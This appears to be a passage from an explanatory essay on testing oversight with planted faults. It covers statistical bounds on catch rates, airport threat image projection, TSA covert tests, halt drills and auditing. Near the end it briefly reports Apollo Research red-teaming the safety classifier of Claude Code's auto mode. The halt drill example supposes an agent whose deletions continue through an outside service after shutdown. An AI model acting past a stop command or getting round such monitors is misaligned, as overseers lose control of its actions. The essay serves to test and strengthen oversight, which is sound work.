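Suppose a reviewer catches all 20 faults in a test. If her true catch rate is *c*, the chance of this result is *c*²⁰. At a catch rate of 86%, that chance is 5%, so the company can say with one-sided 95% confidence that she catches at least 86% of such faults, which means she might still miss one in seven. If she caught 18 of the 20, the company could say with the same confidence only that she catches at least about 72%.

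When a reviewer catches all *n* faults, the lower limit is 0.05^(1/*n*):

| Seeded faults, all caught | Catch rate is at least (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Dividing 20 faults among four stages leaves five per stage, enough to expose a very bad check but too few to confirm a good one. The calculation also assumes the faults are independent. Twenty versions of the same error mainly show whether the reviewer knows about that error.

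Sampling real output estimates how many faults remain after all the checks. Suppose an expert examines 300 randomly chosen releases and finds nothing wrong. If 1% of releases were faulty, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can therefore say with about 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%. A quick way to get this limit is to divide three by the sample size.

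The 1% limit holds only if the expert misses nothing. If she catches 60% of faults, the limit rises to about 1.7% (1% divided by 0.6), so the sample check needs its own test with planted faults. Even a true limit of 1% may be too weak, because it allows up to 500 faulty releases in 50,000.

### Estimating the faults nobody found

Two reviewers who work independently can help estimate how many faults both of them missed. Suppose one finds 20 faults in a large code change, the other finds 15, and 10 faults appear on both lists. The first reviewer found 10 of the second reviewer's 15, which suggests that she catches two-thirds of all faults. If her 20 faults are two-thirds of the total, there are about 30. In general,

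estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both.

Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different faults, so about five remain. With counts this small, the true number could easily be several higher or lower. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. In the earlier example, half of all faults are easy, with a 90% catch rate, and half are hard, with a 30% catch rate. Out of 100 faults, each reviewer would find 60, and they would have 45 in common. The formula gives a total of 80. The reviewers have found 75 between them, so the formula implies that only five remain, but 25 do. If neither reviewer knows about the lifetime subscribers, that fault won't enter the calculation.

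The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on security and the other on billing, their lists will overlap less than their catch rates would suggest. Both should look for the same kinds of fault, and someone should remove false alarms from the lists before counting.

### False threats in airport scans

Airports have used seeded faults for over twenty years. In threat image projection, software inserts a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they see a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, they examine the bag again without the inserted image. Airports typically do this with 1% to 4% of bags.

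In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these projections, seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They also analysed 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through. Screeners who detected more of the fictional threats were also more likely to catch the real items, so the scores were useful. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fictional ones. Someone who catches 90% of planted faults therefore won't necessarily catch 90% of real ones.

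Scores based on roughly 100 projections per screener had a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for someone. Reaching that level took an average of 214 projections. A software company that plants two faults a month would need almost nine years to test one reviewer that many times. Such a company should use the results to judge its review process and be very cautious about using them to rank staff.

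The average score at the airport rose over the four years. Screeners may have become better at finding threats, or they may have learned to recognise the images, and the data can't separate these explanations. An earlier study of another airport found that screeners considered roughly a third of the projected images unrealistic. As scores approached the maximum, they became less useful for distinguishing stronger screeners from weaker ones. By the last six months, it took 189 projections to reach the reliability that 93 had given in the first six months.

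Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found a similar problem with easy images. Over seven months, screeners' scores on odd days only weakly predicted their scores on even days (a correlation of 0.33). For harder images of whole bags, the correlation was above 0.9 with at least six months of data.

Scoring people only on detection can also reward them for raising too many alarms. The cabin baggage screeners raised alarms on between 0% and 19% of ordinary bags. The system's records didn't show how many of those alarms were false, because alarms on real threats were recorded in the same way. Systems that can insert images of whole harmless bags don't have this problem. For the same reason, a software test should include sound changes as well as faulty ones.

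Planting fictional threats may also help screeners stay alert for real ones, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If the airport stops planting them, the catch rate may fall below the measured level. Feedback can also mislead screeners, who may assume that a bag is safe once the system tells them it contained no fictional threat.

### Undercover tests in the United States

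In June 2015, Fishel, Thomas and colleagues reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* that undercover testers carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, but the screener who then searched him missed the fake bomb taped to his back. Government officials confirmed the results to CNN (*TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*, 2015). The detailed results are classified, but Roth (2016), the inspector general responsible for the tests, told the Senate that they were "troubling and disappointing".

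A catch rate of 3 in 70 is about 4%, far below the 79% at the European airport. The gap is weak evidence of which screeners were better, because the tests were different. A former head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, had called such testers "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. A catch rate depends on how difficult the planted faults are to spot, so a company should publish examples of those faults with the rate.

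TSA had also been running its own covert tests, with better results. *TSA Should Ensure Testing Data Are Complete and Fully Used* (2016), by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that screeners did worse when a contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports than when local staff ran them. TSA suspected that local staff had trouble keeping their tests secret, partly because screeners could recognise the people carrying the items.

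GAO's *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019) describes some simple giveaways. At one airport, the official in charge stood at the checkpoint during tests, and at another, the testers always used the same bag. A separate, more careful TSA inspection team told the airport's security director only just before the tests began, tested several checkpoints at once, and left after the first round because word would spread. In a software company, an engineer from another team could write the planted changes, vary their style, and submit them under different names.

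### Halt drills

Seeded faults test whether people notice a problem. To test whether they can stop it, the company runs a halt drill. It starts a harmless job on a copy of its live system, sets off an alarm without telling the supervisor in advance, and records the time of each step until the last agent stops acting.

Suppose the supervisor opens the alarm after 40 seconds and presses stop after 90. At 95 seconds, the main program shuts down and the supervisor's screen shows "stopped". But an agent had already passed some deletions to an outside service, which keeps deleting until 9 minutes and 10 seconds after the alarm. That is the time to a full stop, and a drill that ended at 95 seconds would have missed the main weakness, the deletions that continued after the shutdown.

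The second part of the drill tests rollback. Suppose the job deleted 200 test customers. The backup restores 196, of which 190 match the originals in every field. Rollback is 95% complete, with four records missing and six damaged. If the job also sent 40 emails to test addresses, these count as irreversible effects. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring unrecovered effects and their cost, because restoring a system can leave consequences outside it. The drill should also check that held jobs don't run twice after the restart.

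One successful drill proves little, and even five in a row show only that at least 55% of similar halts would succeed. Drills should therefore also take place at difficult times, such as nights, holidays and shift changes. At Citigroup, the usual monitoring team had handed over its alerts eight minutes before the mistaken order.

### How an auditor would judge the records

An auditor should first check whether the company has left out any test results. Suppose the company reports that reviewers caught 19 of 20 seeded faults, or 95%, but the original list contains 26 faults. The company excluded the other six because the reviewer "was interrupted". If reviewers missed all six, the catch rate was 73%. TSA's inspection team guards against this by writing its rules for excluding results before testing begins. It also has to give a confidence interval with each detection rate.

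Missing records need an explanation too. In 2013, nearly 14% of US airports reported no threat image data, partly because the threat image function was switched off on some new X-ray machines. Ding and colleagues set a useful example in their survey of AI research systems by marking missing information as missing instead of guessing. Their two coders also agreed more often about whether a system's developers had released certain files than about how autonomous the system was. An auditor should likewise expect checking whether a record exists to be easier than judging what it shows.

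The auditor can then plant a few new faults. If the company claims a 90% catch rate and its reviewers catch only five of the auditor's ten faults, chance is an unlikely explanation, because reviewers with a true catch rate of 90% would catch five or fewer only about once in 600 tests. The auditor's faults may be harder to catch, so the next step is to compare them with the company's.

Finally, the auditor should ask what the company did about the faults its reviewers missed. TSA began a new process for fixing security weaknesses in 2015, and its inspection team submitted nine. By September 2018, TSA had formally resolved none of them through this process, and in some cases it had taken up to seven months just to assign an office to the problem. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) found weaknesses in screeners' performance and equipment two years after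 the failures of 2015.

Auditors of AI systems have little agreed guidance on what counts as passing an oversight test. Gaube and colleagues note that legal requirements for oversight are hard to turn into measurable criteria. A company can still set its own standard before the test, such as catching 95% of wrongful deletions and fully stopping the system within a minute.

### Learned patterns and rare faults

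Reviewers and automated checks can both learn to pass a test without getting better at the job. One remedy is to keep some of the test faults secret. When Apollo Research attacked Claude Code's auto mode, it shared some successful attacks with Anthropic and kept others secret. After Anthropic strengthened the system, the system caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The improvement therefore extended to attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. Anthropic warns that the miss rate on these artificial attacks isn't the miss rate in ordinary use.

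Rare, severe faults are harder to test for. To show by sampling that fewer than one release in 100,000 would destroy the customer database, an expert would have to examine about 300,000 releases and find no such fault. Planting the fault takes much less work and shows whether reviewers recognise it. But if the company plants it every week, reviewers may catch it more often than they would if they saw it once in ten years.

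Testers can also plant only the faults they think of. If everyone at the company has forgotten about the lifetime subscribers, nobody will write a test in which the pipeline deletes them, and the reviewers could catch every planted fault and still approve the real one. A cap on deletions would still limit the damage, and a halt drill can test the cap and the rollback without anyone predicting what will go wrong.
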